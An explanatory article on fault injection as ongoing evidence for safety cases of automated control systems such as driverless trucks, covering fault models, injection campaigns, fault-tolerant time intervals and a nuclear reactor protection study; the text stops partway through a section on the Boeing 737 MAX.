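# Fault injection as continuing evidence for the safety cases of automated control systems

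## What is a safety case, and what is fault injection?

An automated control system measures some part of the physical world, computes a response and acts on it without waiting for a person. Examples include cruise control, aircraft flight computers, insulin pumps and driverless trucks. A malfunction in any of these can kill someone, so the people who build and run them often have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment.

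Fault injection is one source of evidence for a safety case. Engineers deliberately introduce a fault, or the error it would cause, and observe how the system responds. They can do this on a prototype before approval and repeat it years later on the system in service. A design review, the more traditional source, describes the system as it was at the time of the review.

### The control loop

A control loop has four parts. The plant is whatever the system controls, which for a driverless truck is the vehicle. Sensors measure the plant and its surroundings. The controller, nearly always software, compares those measurements with what the plant should be doing and computes a command. Actuators such as the brakes and the steering motor carry out the command. The sensors then measure how the plant responds, and the cycle repeats, typically many times a second. This feedback lets the loop correct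 for a gust of wind or a worn tyre, but it also means that a wrong measurement soon leads to a wrong steering angle.

Safety mechanisms around the loop are the parts of the system that detect a fault or limit its consequences. Examples are a monitor that checks whether sensor messages arrive on time and a backup computer with its own power supply. When an automated vehicle cannot safely continue, these mechanisms should bring it to a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable state such as stopped on the shoulder. They do almost nothing during ordinary driving, so the truck would drive just as well if half of them had stopped working. Fault injection addresses the resulting problem, which is that ordinary driving gives little evidence that the mechanisms work.

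### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, though the words are near synonyms in everyday speech. They mostly follow the definitions that Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues published in 2004 in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A failure is a departure from correct service. An error is a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error.

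Vibration might crack a solder joint in a truck's front lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. The crack is a fault, but it can stay dormant for months because current still flows across the joint. If the joint then opens in cold weather and the lidar's processor halts, the halt is an error inside the lidar. The lidar fails when it stops sending data.

The truck has not failed yet. The lidar's sudden silence is a new, external fault for the truck's perception software, and it causes a new error there. The list of obstacles goes stale and still shows the lane as empty, as it was half a second ago. If nothing intervenes and the truck hits a stopped car, the truck has failed too. The same event is therefore a failure of the lidar and a fault in the truck, so the right word depends on which system is being discussed.

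Many errors never get that far. The software may overwrite a bad value before using it, or a second sensor may supply a good one. Designing a system to handle errors this way is called fault tolerance, which Avižienis and colleagues divide into detecting the error and then recovering from it. They warn that a system that compensates for errors automatically can hide the gradual loss of the spare parts it relies on. A truck with two front lidars may drive normally after one fails, and unless something reports the loss, nobody learns that a second failure would leave the truck without front lidar. The mechanisms that provide fault tolerance can also contain faults.

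### Claims, argument and evidence

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces the safety case to a series of industrial disasters in Britain: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical plant explosion of 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. The practice has since spread to railways, cars, aviation, medical devices and defence, which share no single definition of it. *Safety Case Development*, by Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, gives a working definition that requires "a clear, comprehensive and defensible argument" that the system will be acceptably safe throughout its life. Showing that a system will stay safe for that long takes much more than a sound design on the day of approval.

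A safety case starts from a claim, a statement that can be true or false. For the truck, one claim might be that it stops safely if it loses its front lidar. No single measurement can settle that, so the safety case divides it into smaller claims that measurements can settle: that the truck detects the loss within a stated time, that it starts to brake within a stated time after detection, and that it then stops without hitting anything, using its remaining sensors. The safety case also needs a justification for why these smaller claims are together enough to establish the original one.

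The sub-claims depend closely on one another, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the truck travels at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), its remaining sensors cover 150 metres of road ahead, and it can brake at 3 metres per second squared. The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 625/6, about 104 metres. That leaves 46 metres for detection and reaction, which the truck covers in about 1.8 seconds. If the lidar sends ten messages a second and the monitor reports a loss only after ten missing messages, detecting the loss takes up one second of that time.

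Each sub-claim needs its own evidence:

- For detection, engineers need timing records from many losses of lidar data, and a definition of "loss". A unit that goes silent is easy to detect. A unit that keeps repeating its last good image may not be.
- For reaction time, they need the delay between detection and the brake command, measured on the truck's real computer while that computer is busy.
- For the manoeuvre, they need braking trials and simulations over the loads, gradients and road surfaces that the truck will meet. A wet road could take away the 3 metres per second squared, and the 46 metres with it.

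Fault injection can supply much of the first two and some of the third. It contributes little to a claim such as "the hazard list is complete", which needs a different kind of support.

Arguments like this are inductive, so the evidence makes the claim more probable but never proves it. Hawkins therefore wants developers to challenge their own case while they build it, in two ways. A rebuttal is evidence that the claim is false, while an undercutting challenge is a reason to doubt that the existing evidence supports the claim. A trial in which the truck fails to stop would rebut the lidar claim. If every trial used a lidar that went silent, discovering that real lidars usually freeze instead would undercut it. Hawkins's worked example is an insulin pump whose top claim, that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use", rests on one sub-claim for each hazard in a log (blood sugar too low,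 blood sugar too high, and infection). The developers then receive a report that the casing material caused allergic reactions in users of earlier pumps. The log does not include this hazard, so they have to revise the argument.

Hawkins has a reason to insist on this. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft was lost in Afghanistan. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review of the accident, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a competent one would have prevented the loss. Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases, objects that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that agrees with them. She seems right about how people behave, and this is an argument for tests that can prove them wrong. Fault injection can be such a test, but a team that injects only the faults it knows the system can handle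 will learn nothing from it.

### What a design review examines

In a design review, engineers study the specifications, drawings, code and analyses, mostly without running the system, and judge whether it would be safe if it worked as described. They rely mainly on a few standard analyses, and Wilson and colleagues point out that none of these is powerful enough on its own.

The team starts with hazard analysis, asking what harm the system could do and how. In one form of this analysis, a hazard and operability study, they apply a list of prompts ("none", "more", "late", "reversed") to each item in the design and ask what each would mean. For example, applying "late" to lidar data quickly leads them to the stale obstacle list.

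Failure modes and effects analysis works upwards from the components. Analysts list the ways each one can fail, then trace how each failure would affect the rest of the system. The lidar might stop sending data, freeze, lose part of its field of view or report slightly wrong distances. Each failure gets a row in a table, with its effect and the mechanism that should catch it.

A fault tree starts from one bad outcome, such as "the truck does not stop after losing its front lidar", and works down to the events that could cause it. These events are joined by "or" where any one is enough and by "and" where all of them must happen together. If each basic event has a probability, the analyst can compute the probability of the bad outcome. An event tree instead starts from an initial event and works forward in time, branching at each mechanism that might or might not work.

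The arithmetic depends heavily on assumptions about independence. Wilson and colleagues use the example of an architecture with two lanes, or parallel channels, either of which can do the job. If each lane fails with a probability of one in ten thousand in any hour, and the lanes fail independently, both fail in the same hour with a probability of one in a hundred million. But if just one lane failure in a hundred comes from a shared cause, such as a common power supply or the same software bug, the probability for the same architecture is about one in a million, a hundred times higher.

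Design review is still valuable because reviewers can work before any hardware exists and can reason about combinations of events that nobody could stage on a test track. But their conclusions apply to the system as it was when they reviewed it. The truck will get new software, replacement sensors and new routes, and its connectors will corrode. Wilson and colleagues also found that safety documents often leave out the formulas and assumptions behind a calculation, so when an input changes, someone has to reconstruct the original analyst's work.

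### Fault injection and where it came from

Avižienis and colleagues describe fault injection as testing in which faults or errors form part of the test pattern. An ordinary test feeds the truck normal sensor data and checks that it drives properly. An injection test starts with the same data but removes the front lidar input at a chosen moment. *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools*, by Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, says the experiment needs a target system, a workload that keeps it doing realistic work, an injector, and a monitor that records what happens. It also needs a fault model, which states the faults to inject and their location, type, timing and duration. *A View on the Past and Future of Fault Injection*, by Silva, Barbosa and colleagues, observes that testing a system for all possible failures is not feasible, so someone has to choose which faults to include.

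Engineers run fault injection experiments to find and repair defects in the safety mechanisms, and to estimate coverage, the probability that the mechanisms handle a fault once it has occurred.

Fault injection has at least two origins. By the 1970s at the latest, hardware engineers were shorting connections on circuit boards to see how a computer would respond. Around the same time, programmers took up fault seeding, in which someone hides known bugs in a program and testers try to find them. Gerald Weinberg proposed it in *The Psychology of Computer Programming* (1971) as a way to counter overconfidence. He took the idea from SAGE, an American air-defence network whose operators spent hours watching radar screens for aircraft that almost never came. Artificial aircraft on the screens kept the operators alert and made it possible to measure how many each one missed.

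Harlan Mills of IBM used seeding to estimate how many bugs remain in a program. If testers find 80 of 100 planted bugs and also find 40 real ones, they have presumably found about 80 per cent of the real bugs too, so the program started with around 50 and still contains about 10. The estimate is valid only if the planted bugs are as hard to find as the real ones. This condition has been a problem for fault injection ever since. It is known as representativeness, meaning how closely the injected faults and the test conditions match those that the system meets in use.

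Engineers then applied fault injection to control systems. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, sponsored a programme that applied more than 2,500 simulated hardware faults, at the level of individual chip pins, to a digital flight control system in a NASA laboratory. Researchers in Toulouse used a tool called Messaline on a computerised railway interlocking, the equipment that stops signals and points from setting up conflicting routes. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has published research on fault injection for the digital controls of power plants. Meanwhile, other groups began injecting software faults. *Assessing Dependability with Software Fault Injection* (Natella, Cotroneo and Madeira, 2016) surveys this work, which aims to anticipate the worst that faulty software could do. According to Silva and colleagues, carmakers took up fault injection more widely after ISO 26262, the functional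 safety standard for road vehicles, recommended it. It has since been used on automated vehicles, including the driverless trucks of the US company Aurora, which has tested the loss of a lidar.

### Creating the demand

The artificial aircraft on the SAGE screens illustrate the main reason for injecting faults into a system already in service. Dangerous faults are rare in normal operation, so a safety mechanism may go unused for years, leaving its owners with very little evidence that it still works.

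Suppose, again with invented figures, that a front lidar fails on average once in 20,000 hours of driving and that a truck drives 3,000 hours a year. Each truck then loses its lidar about once in seven years. Suppose also that a software update accidentally lengthens the monitor's waiting time from one second to five. This doesn't affect normal driving, so the defect stays hidden until the next real loss of the lidar, on average seven years later, when the truck is travelling at 90 km/h. If engineers inject a lidar loss once a month, they find the defect after about two weeks on average, at a time and place they have chosen.

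A large fleet weakens this argument somewhat. A thousand such trucks would lose about 150 lidars a year between them, and an operator who recorded every case carefully would learn a lot without injecting any faults. But those failures would happen on public roads, and rarer combinations, such as a lidar loss during a failure of the backup computer, would still be very rare. Hsueh and colleagues add that operating conditions in the field vary so widely that the statistics become doubtful. In an experiment, engineers can hold the speed, load and weather fixed and vary only the fault.

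An injected fault has to reach something that is running. In experiments with Ferrari, a software injection tool from the University of Texas at Austin, many faults in input/output routines and system libraries went undetected because the computer seldom used those routines. Similarly, injecting a lidar loss into a parked truck might show engineers that a warning light comes on but nothing about braking.

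Fault injection also cannot reveal how often faults occur, since the experimenters decide that themselves. Hsueh and colleagues say that it cannot provide measures such as the mean time between failures, and that it suits only the study of emulated faults. The lidar's failure rate has to come from the manufacturer's tests or the fleet's repair records. The injection experiments show what the truck does after a fault, which is the other half of the risk.

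## How is a fault injected into an automated controller?

Engineers inject faults in campaigns, each a series of experiments to test one claim. A common scheme for planning a campaign is FARM, from *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993). The name stands for the faults to inject, the activations (what the system is doing at the time), the readouts the experimenters record, and the measures they calculate from the readouts.

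Their own campaign tested Delta-4, a fault-tolerant network of four computers. Each computer had a network controller designed to disconnect it from the others if something went wrong. The team used Messaline, the tool from the railway interlocking tests, to force voltages high or low on the pins of 86 chips in one of these controllers. They ran almost 20,000 experiments of about five minutes each, or roughly ten weeks of continuous running.

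### Choosing the faults

A campaign needs a claim that a test could show to be false. Based on the figures in the earlier example, one such claim is that the truck starts to brake within 1.8 seconds of losing its front lidar. The claim that the truck "copes with" the loss would be too vague.

The hazard analysis then supplies the faults. Each lidar row in the truck's failure modes and effects analysis becomes one or more entries in the fault model. For a frozen lidar, the entry might be to repeat the last good message to the perception software for five seconds, starting 20 seconds into the run. The engineers also have to specify whether the repeated messages carry old timestamps or new ones. A monitor that checks timestamps will catch messages with old timestamps but may miss those with new ones, so the campaign needs both versions.

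Sensor and actuator signals go wrong in a fairly small number of ways. In *Hardware-in-the-Loop-Based Real-Time Fault Injection Framework for Dynamic Behavior Analysis*, Abboush, Bamal and colleagues (2022) used nine of them on a simulated petrol engine. They scaled a signal, shifted it by a constant, added noise or spikes, let it drift, held it at one value or at its limit, delayed it, or dropped some of its messages.

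Engineers usually inject the errors a fault would cause rather than the fault itself, because suppressing a lidar's messages is easier than cracking a solder joint at a chosen moment. Arlat and Crouzet (2003) argue that comparing errors is also a more practical way to judge whether injected faults represent real ones than comparing the faults themselves. Suppressed messages can stand in for a cracked joint if the perception software receives the same data in both cases.

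Even a narrow fault model describes far more experiments than anyone can run. *The Art of Fault Injection* (Benso and Di Carlo, 2011) calculates the number by multiplying the types of fault by the locations and by the possible injection times. A megabyte of memory contains about 8 million bits. If a controller runs 100 cycles a second for one minute, there are about 50 billion ways to flip one of those bits at the start of one cycle. Engineers therefore run only a sample, and how large it should be is a statistical question.

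Benso and Di Carlo complain that some researchers choose bit flips only because they are easy to inject. The injector stops the program, flips the bit and lets the program continue. A permanent fault is harder to inject because the injector has to restore the wrong value whenever the program overwrites it, and this extra work can slow a real-time system too much.

### Choosing the workload

For the truck, the activations are its speed, load, route and surrounding traffic when the fault arrives. The choice of activations can greatly change the result. In *FaultGene* (2026), Yuan and Kurdahi made an automated driving system lose some of its camera frames. With 1 per cent of frames missing, the system completed at least 97 per cent of its runs in each of the three manoeuvres tested. With 10 per cent missing, it completed 94 per cent of runs when following another vehicle and 89 per cent on a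 sharp bend, but only 55 per cent when overtaking. Engineers who tested only vehicle following would have underestimated the effect of lost frames.

Preparing such tests by hand is slow, so Yuan and Kurdahi also trained a language model to write them. They estimate that this cuts the preparation time by a factor of 72. The generated tests showed the same trend, but somewhat overestimated the system's performance in the hardest case, where it completed 62 per cent of the overtaking runs.

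Once the engineers have a workload, they run it without any fault. They compare every later run with this reference run, or golden run. Two fault-free runs on real hardware may not match exactly, so it makes sense to repeat the reference run a few times to learn how much variation is normal.

The reference run can also show which injections would be pointless. *ProFIPy* (2020) describes a tool for injecting software faults that first logs which candidate locations the workload reaches, then drops the rest from the plan. Without this step, many faults land in code that seldom or never runs, as in the Ferrari experiments. Benso and Di Carlo warn against counting such faults as harmless.

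### Where the fault goes in

The same controller offers several injection points. These are the main ones for the truck:

| Injection point | Example | What it tests | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Lidar messages stop or freeze | The whole chain from perception to braking | The lidar's internal self-checks |
| Messages between computers | The obstacle list arrives 200 milliseconds late | Timeouts, sequence counters and checksums | Faults inside the computer that sends the list |
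| Memory and registers | One bit flips in the stored speed | Plausibility checks and processor exceptions | Faults in the sensors and the vehicle's mechanics |
| Controller output | The steering command holds its last value | Independent monitors and the backup computer | The controller's checks on its own inputs |
| Actuator | The steering motor gives half the commanded torque | Feedback control and actuator monitoring | Most of the software upstream |

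The fault has to enter upstream of the safety mechanism that the claim depends on. If the lidar monitor counts messages as they arrive and the injector removes them just after the monitor, the monitor will report a healthy lidar, and the truck will fail a test that it might have passed with a real lidar failure. The injector can also introduce a fault too early. Many memories store check bits that let the hardware detect a flipped bit. If the injector changes a value with an ordinary write instruction, the hardware calculates new check bits to match, so the test bypasses the error detection.

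The choice of method also depends on where each one can inject a fault. Benso and Di Carlo note that a simulation lets experimenters put a fault almost anywhere in the model, while software on the real machine can change only the locations it can address. Equipment that acts directly on the hardware, such as pin probes or lasers, is expensive and reaches fewer places, but the experiments are very realistic.

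### Simulation, hardware in the loop and the test track

In a simulation, both the controller and the vehicle are software. Engineers can repeat a run exactly, change one variable at a time and crash the vehicle as often as they like. But the simulated tyres, sensors and road are only as accurate as their models, and the controller usually doesn't run on its real computer, so its timing may be wrong. A simulated controller might always finish its calculation in 10 milliseconds when the real one sometimes needs 30.

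Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the real control computer to a simulated vehicle, so it captures delays and scheduling effects that a pure simulation can miss. In Yuan and Kurdahi's set-up, a workstation simulated the road and streamed camera images to an embedded computer, which ran the driving software and returned control commands 100 times a second. The researchers could delay camera data, misalign the cameras or flip bits in the embedded computer's processors. The camera images and the vehicle's response are still artificial.

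Abboush and colleagues describe intermediate settings in which engineers first test a model of the controller, then the code generated from that model, and then the code on the target processor. The processor test runs without real-time constraints, so it can show that the calculations are correct but not that they finish in time.

On a test track, the vehicle, tyres and weather are real, but engineers have much less control. They cannot reproduce the same wet patch twice, each run takes time to set up, and a failed test at 90 km/h could destroy the truck. They may use foam targets, lower speeds and a safety driver, which make the test less like the situation in the claim. The safety driver may also intervene before anyone learns whether the truck would have stopped by itself. Injecting faults on public roads requires even stricter precautions.

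A sensible campaign uses all three settings, with most runs in simulation, and repeats some faults across them to see whether the results agree. *Sabotage* (2018), an article by the Spanish research centre Tecnalia about its own simulation tool, recommends a cheaper version of this check, in which engineers compare simulated results with tests on a model car.

### Disturbance from the injector

The injector itself can change the system's behaviour. Skarin, Barbosa and Karlsson (2010), in *Comparing and Validating Measurements of Dependability Attributes*, measured this on a prototype brake controller with no mechanical backup. They flipped the same 1,000 register bits, one per run, with each of three techniques: through the processor's debugging port, with a routine that the processor ran at a breakpoint, and with extra code patched into the brake program.

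The debugging port gave the same results as the patched code for 986 of the 1,000 errors, but matched the breakpoint routine for only 933. Skarin and colleagues traced the differences to memory that the brake program had never initialised. A flipped bit sometimes made the program read from this memory, where the software for the breakpoint routine had left values. The overall percentages hardly differed between techniques, so the disturbance matters more when diagnosing a single run than when estimating an average.

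It is harder to keep fault injection from changing the controller's timing. The patched code executes as many as 21 extra instructions each time the program reaches the chosen point. In ten benchmark programs, this increased the number of instructions executed by less than 1 per cent on average, but by 187 per cent in the worst case, where the chosen point was inside a frequently repeated loop. Using the debugging port required no changes to the program, but communication through the port was so slow and irregular that Skarin and colleagues considered it unsuitable for real-time systems. Abboush and colleagues object to adding fault blocks to a controller model because the blocks also take time to execute, so they altered the signals on the vehicle's data network instead.

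Engineers can check whether the injector itself changes the result by running the workload with the injector installed but idle. If the result differs from that of the ordinary reference run, the injector is responsible.

### Confirming the fault and classifying the outcome

After each run, the engineers first have to check that the fault took effect. Arlat and colleagues attached current sensors to their injection devices and found that 93 per cent of the injected faults had caused an error. In a second experiment, on an operating system, Skarin and colleagues kept only the 499 of 1,000 register runs in which the program reached the injection point. The error affected the targeted task in 55 of those 499 runs, or 11 per cent. Dividing by all 1,000 would have halved that figure and made the system look more robust.

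For the truck, the readouts would include the lidar data downstream of the injector, the time of any alarm, the brake command and the truck's position. Recording too much can slow the controller, and Benso and Di Carlo warn that in a real-time system recording must not affect timing.

Arlat and colleagues sort the runs by whether the fault became an error, whether the system detected it and whether the system tolerated it. Applied to the truck, this gives five outcomes:

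- Not activated: the lidar data never changed, so the run says nothing about the safety mechanisms.
- Detected and tolerated: the monitor reports the loss and the truck stops safely.
- Detected but not tolerated: the monitor reports the loss, but the truck brakes too late.
- Tolerated without detection: the truck stops safely although the monitor reported nothing.
- Neither detected nor tolerated: the truck carries on and hits the obstacle.

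Tolerance without detection is the hardest outcome to interpret. Another, unobserved mechanism may have handled the error, or the error may still be in the system and cause a failure later. Arlat and colleagues suggest that a cautious analyst can count these runs as failures.

A control system also needs a physical criterion, because a wrong output is not always dangerous. When Skarin and colleagues used the debugging port to flip register bits in the brake controller, 764 of the 1,000 runs produced outputs that differed from the reference run. The designers had allowed wrong outputs that had no significant effect on the wheel, but they had to prevent a locked wheel or a loss of braking. Comparing outputs bit by bit cannot distinguish acceptable errors from dangerous ones, so the experimenters also have to look at what the wheel does.

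Finally, engineers calculate coverage from the activated faults alone. They also calculate latency, the delay between an error and its detection. A response that hasn't happened when a run ends might have come later or not at all. Arlat and colleagues count it as missing, which makes their coverage estimate pessimistic. Benso and Di Carlo say engineers should still include faults in the totals if they skipped injecting them because they could predict the outcome.

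### The fault-tolerant time interval

A safety mechanism can respond correctly but too late. The deadline is the fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI), which *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) defines as the time from when a fault occurs to when a safety goal is violated. ISO 26262 calls for developers to identify this interval and divide it into parts, such as detection and reaction, but according to the paper it gives very little guidance on how.

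Suppose a steering fault makes a vehicle drift sideways at 0.5 metres per second when its side is 0.6 metres from the edge of the lane. The vehicle reaches the edge after 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 seconds, so detection and reaction must both happen within that time. If a monitor compares the commanded steering angle with the measured one every 100 milliseconds and reports a fault after five disagreements in a row, detection takes up to 0.5 seconds. That leaves at least 0.7 seconds for the reaction.

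The vehicle keeps drifting while the steering is being corrected. If a backup steering motor can slow the sideways motion at 1 metre per second squared, the vehicle drifts another 0.5²/(2 × 1) = 0.125 metres before it is moving parallel to the lane again. The correction therefore has to begin no later than 0.95 seconds after the fault, which leaves 0.45 seconds for the switch to the backup motor instead of 0.7. The time available is even shorter in practice, because a wheel stuck at an angle makes the vehicle follow a curve, so the sideways drift gets faster.

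Engineers can use fault injection to measure the interval and to test whether the system meets it. To measure it, they disable the safety mechanism, inject the fault and time how long the vehicle takes to cross the line. They then enable the mechanism and check whether it keeps the vehicle in the lane.

Uriagereka, Lattarulo and colleagues (2017), in *Fault Injection method for Safety and Controllability Evaluation of Automated Driving*, measured the interval for the lateral control of an urban vehicle, meaning the function that steers it along its planned path. They worked entirely in simulation. The vehicle found its position with differential GPS, a more accurate form of satellite positioning, and calculated its steering command as

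K₁ × lateral error + K₂ × angular error + K₃ × curvature

where the lateral error is the sideways distance from the path, the angular error is the difference in heading, and the Ks are fixed weights. A wrong GPS position therefore produces a wrong lateral error, and the vehicle steers to correct an error that doesn't exist.

The team's scenario, taken from a hazard analysis, was a turn at a city intersection at up to 45 km/h. The lane was 2.5 metres wide and the vehicle 1.19 metres, leaving 0.655 metres on each side. A run failed if the lateral error exceeded this margin or the steering reached its limit. The team added blocks called saboteurs to the simulation to alter either the GPS coordinates or the steering command. They tried faults of different durations and compared each run with a fault-free one.

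The paper reports worst-case intervals of 645 milliseconds for steering faults and 625 milliseconds for GPS faults, and attributes the small difference to processing time in the controller. It also states that the vehicle can tolerate a permanent GPS failure for 177 milliseconds, but the text does not explain how this fits with the 625-millisecond figure. The paper describes both timing how long the vehicle takes to fail and trying different fault durations. These methods can give different answers because a vehicle can keep moving sideways after the signal returns, which may or may not explain the gap.

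The team's hazard analysis assumed that a human driver could take over in about one second, which would be too late under any of the three figures. The vehicle therefore needs an automatic response, and Uriagereka and colleagues suggest that such a tight limit may require redundant components. The exact figures are less reliable than this conclusion because they come from a model of one vehicle in one scenario.

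### Combining injection with formal verification

Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of a system meets a stated requirement in every situation the model allows. An injection campaign tests the real system, or a detailed simulation of it, but only in a tiny fraction of those situations. *Towards Formal Fault Injection for Safety Assessment of Automated Systems* (Farooqui and Sangchoolie, 2023) proposes using each method to make up for the other's weakness.

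Formal methods can narrow the search for faults to inject. Engineers can use a precise specification to identify the faults most likely to violate a requirement and try those first. Falsification tools, which already search for inputs that violate a requirement, could search for faults at the same time. Farooqui and Sangchoolie also want a formal language for describing injection experiments, so that a regulator or an outside auditor could repeat them.

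Fault injection shows how the system actually fails. Designers can use these results to improve the fault trees and failure tables that formal tools generate early in a project. Learning algorithms could also build a model of the system from its behaviour with and without faults, and engineers could then analyse that model.

In a much older example of the idea, *Fault Injection for Formal Testing of Fault Tolerance*, Avresky, Arlat and colleagues (1996) tested a Delta-4 protocol that coordinated copies of a program running on different computers. Others had already formally verified the protocol's specification. The researchers turned its state table into 157 logical statements, reduced these to 54, and used those 54 to build a tree of possible executions. They used the tree to determine when to inject a wrong message and how the protocol should then end.

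In one experiment, the real program did not end as the tree predicted because of a mistake in the code that compared the copies' signatures. The designer had seen the program misbehave intermittently but had struggled to diagnose it. Another experiment exposed a wrong variable in the state table that the programmers had corrected only in the code. The proof hadn't prevented either mistake, and random injection might have taken a long time to hit the right message at the right moment.

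Scaling this up to a vehicle is difficult. Farooqui and Sangchoolie tried it on a simulation of one car following another along a 750-metre road. They translated the car models into a form that a logic solver could search for dangerous faults, and separately tried to learn a model from the simulator. Both attempts ran into state-space explosion, in which the number of situations to consider grows too fast for the computer, and the learning often did not finish. VALU3S's *Inject and detect*, a European research project's account of injection tests on a railway control system, calls building a model of the whole use case by hand "a cumbersome task". The approach looks more practical for a small, critical component, such as the 3,500 lines of protocol code that Avresky and colleagues tested, than for a complete vehicle.

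## What does fault injection find that a design review misses?

Design reviewers study a description of the system, so they can miss differences between that description and the system as built. Fault injection tests the built system, but only against the faults that experimenters think to inject. How much each limitation matters depends on the type of defect. The most detailed measurements come from a study of nuclear protection equipment, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when a test reproduces only part of a fault.

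### Tests on two reactor protection systems

A reactor protection system shuts down a nuclear reactor when its sensors indicate an accident. A team at the University of Virginia injected more than 20,000 faults into two such systems and reported the results in the NRC's *Development of a Fault Injection-Based Dependability Assessment Methodology for Digital I&C Systems* (2012; I&C means instrumentation and control). The team built both systems from commercial safety-grade equipment that it had agreed not to name, and called them Benchmark System I and Benchmark System II. Each had four channels that monitored coolant flow and two pressures, and the reactor shut down if at least two channels signaled a shutdown.

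In most experiments, a simulator supplied the sensor readings of a loss-of-coolant accident, and the team injected a fault into one channel after the accident began. They flipped bits in the processor's registers and memory. On System I, they also corrupted messages on the network that linked the channels.

Equipment like this suits the comparison because 40 to 50 per cent of its system software exists to detect and handle faults. Reviewers can read that code, but it rarely runs in normal operation.

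In the NRC study, the team saw no processor or memory fault that stopped the system from shutting down the reactor. The systems tested were smaller than those in a real plant, and the team warns against using the results to judge the products.

### Wrong timing

Reviewers can add up the detection times in the design documents, but they cannot easily tell from them how a busy processor will schedule its work. On System I, 88 per cent of the detected memory faults produced an error message within about 1.6 seconds. Less than 10 per cent took much longer, about 10 seconds on average, or 200 of the system's 50-millisecond control cycles.

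The choice of variable alone doesn't explain the slow detections, because the NRC study describes one variable for which detection took less than a second in one run and almost seven seconds in another. This is likely because some self-tests run only when the processor has nothing more urgent to do, so the delay depends on when the fault occurs. The team could not confirm this because it had no access to the self-tests' internal outputs.

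It is also unclear whether the delay was dangerous, because the team forgot to record whether the faulty channel switched off its outputs in the slow cases. They noticed only after the equipment had been taken apart for another organisation. In a separate experiment with 250 register faults, the system detected 156 and switched off the outputs every time, after 17 milliseconds on average. This result is reassuring about register faults but doesn't explain the slow memory faults.

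Reviewers who rely on a system's own records can get the timing wrong too. System II has three processors in each chassis, which compare results and continue with two if one fails. Its error log showed about eight seconds between the first detection of a fault and the switch to two processors. The researchers had seen no such delay in the laboratory, so they ignored the log's timestamps and measured an output signal directly. The NRC study reports a mean of about 30 milliseconds from injection to the switch.

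### A monitor that never triggers

A monitor can look correct in every drawing and still never raise an alarm. In the truck, an update might change the address where the lidar monitor sends its warning, while the brake controller keeps reading the old one. Reviewers could find the mismatch by comparing the two programs line by line, but only if they had the current versions of both. Injecting a lidar loss would expose it in one run.

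A lack of response to an injection is harder to interpret when the fault is a flipped bit, because the program may never have used the wrong value. On System I, 1,730 of 5,743 register injections and 2,597 of 6,744 memory injections produced no response. The table of register results nevertheless lists all 5,743 as "effectively detected". According to the accompanying text, the system detected every fault that had a visible effect, which would be only 4,013.

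Each run on System I lasted 12 seconds, not much longer than the slowest detections, so some runs may have ended before the alarm. The NRC study recommends repeating each run that produced no response with five times the observation time, then lengthening it again, up to about 30 minutes. Engineers should treat any fault that still produces no response as potentially dangerous and read the code to find out why. The team did not have time to do this.

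The message experiments on System I produced more suspicious cases of missing error reports. The researchers altered a message so that its stated length was shorter than its actual length. They changed both copies of the length in the same way and kept the check bit correct, so the receiver could not detect the change from the bits alone. According to the design, higher-level checks should still have caught it. When the disturbance was brief, the sender could often repeat the message successfully, so a missing error report meant little. The researchers therefore extended the disturbance beyond one control cycle, and the system then usually reported a communication error. It did not do so in two runs, with disturbances of 60 and 75 milliseconds. Two runs are too few to diagnose a defect, but they give reviewers a specific piece of code to examine.

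### An unforeseen interaction

Some defects arise between parts that each work as intended. The team injected 8,883 faults into System II's operating system and its function blocks, the standard pieces of software from which engineers assemble an application. In 29 cases, a processor would not restart until someone removed and reinserted its circuit board.

Most of these cases seemed to come from the system's own diagnostics, which count faults and block a restart once the count passes a threshold. This sensibly keeps a frequently faulty processor out of service, but a run of brief, harmless disturbances could also disable a healthy processor until a technician arrives. The team's reliability model allows three minutes for a reboot after a recoverable fault, which is too short to cover that wait. The campaign probably made the problem look more common than it is, because no processor in a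 plant would meet so many faults so quickly.

Design review works better than fault injection when the interaction involves a shared cause. In a few of the NRC study's experiments, the team injected a fault into one channel and another into a second channel 100 milliseconds later. The system tolerated the second fault every time, but the researchers rejected the results as invalid because three of the four channels shared one of the only two equipment chassis they had, so a single fault could affect all three. A reviewer could see this from the wiring diagram. Reviewers can also consider a fire in the cabinet room or a design mistake common to all four channels, neither of which is easy to stage.

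### A missing requirement

An injection run needs a criterion for failure, and experimenters usually take it from the requirements. If nobody has required the truck to detect a frozen lidar, they may leave out that fault or record the lack of an alarm as normal. Injection can still reveal the missing requirement if they judge the run by its physical outcome, such as the truck hitting the foam target despite meeting every written requirement.

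Some missing requirements involve no malfunction. The insulin pump whose casing caused allergic reactions was working correctly, so no injected fault would have revealed the hazard. Someone had to ask what the pump was made of, or read the reports on earlier models. Hazard analysis is the way to find such problems, including a truck that obeys its speed limit when that limit is too high for the road.

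### A wrong assumption about people

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both accidents involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowers the nose when the aircraft meets the oncoming air at too steep an angle. MCAS lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It took its reading from only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors. On both flights that reading was far too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

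Boeing had considered unwanted MCAS activation in its safety assessment. It rated the hazard "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise the movement and correct it. Boeing checked this assumption in a flight simulator before certification.

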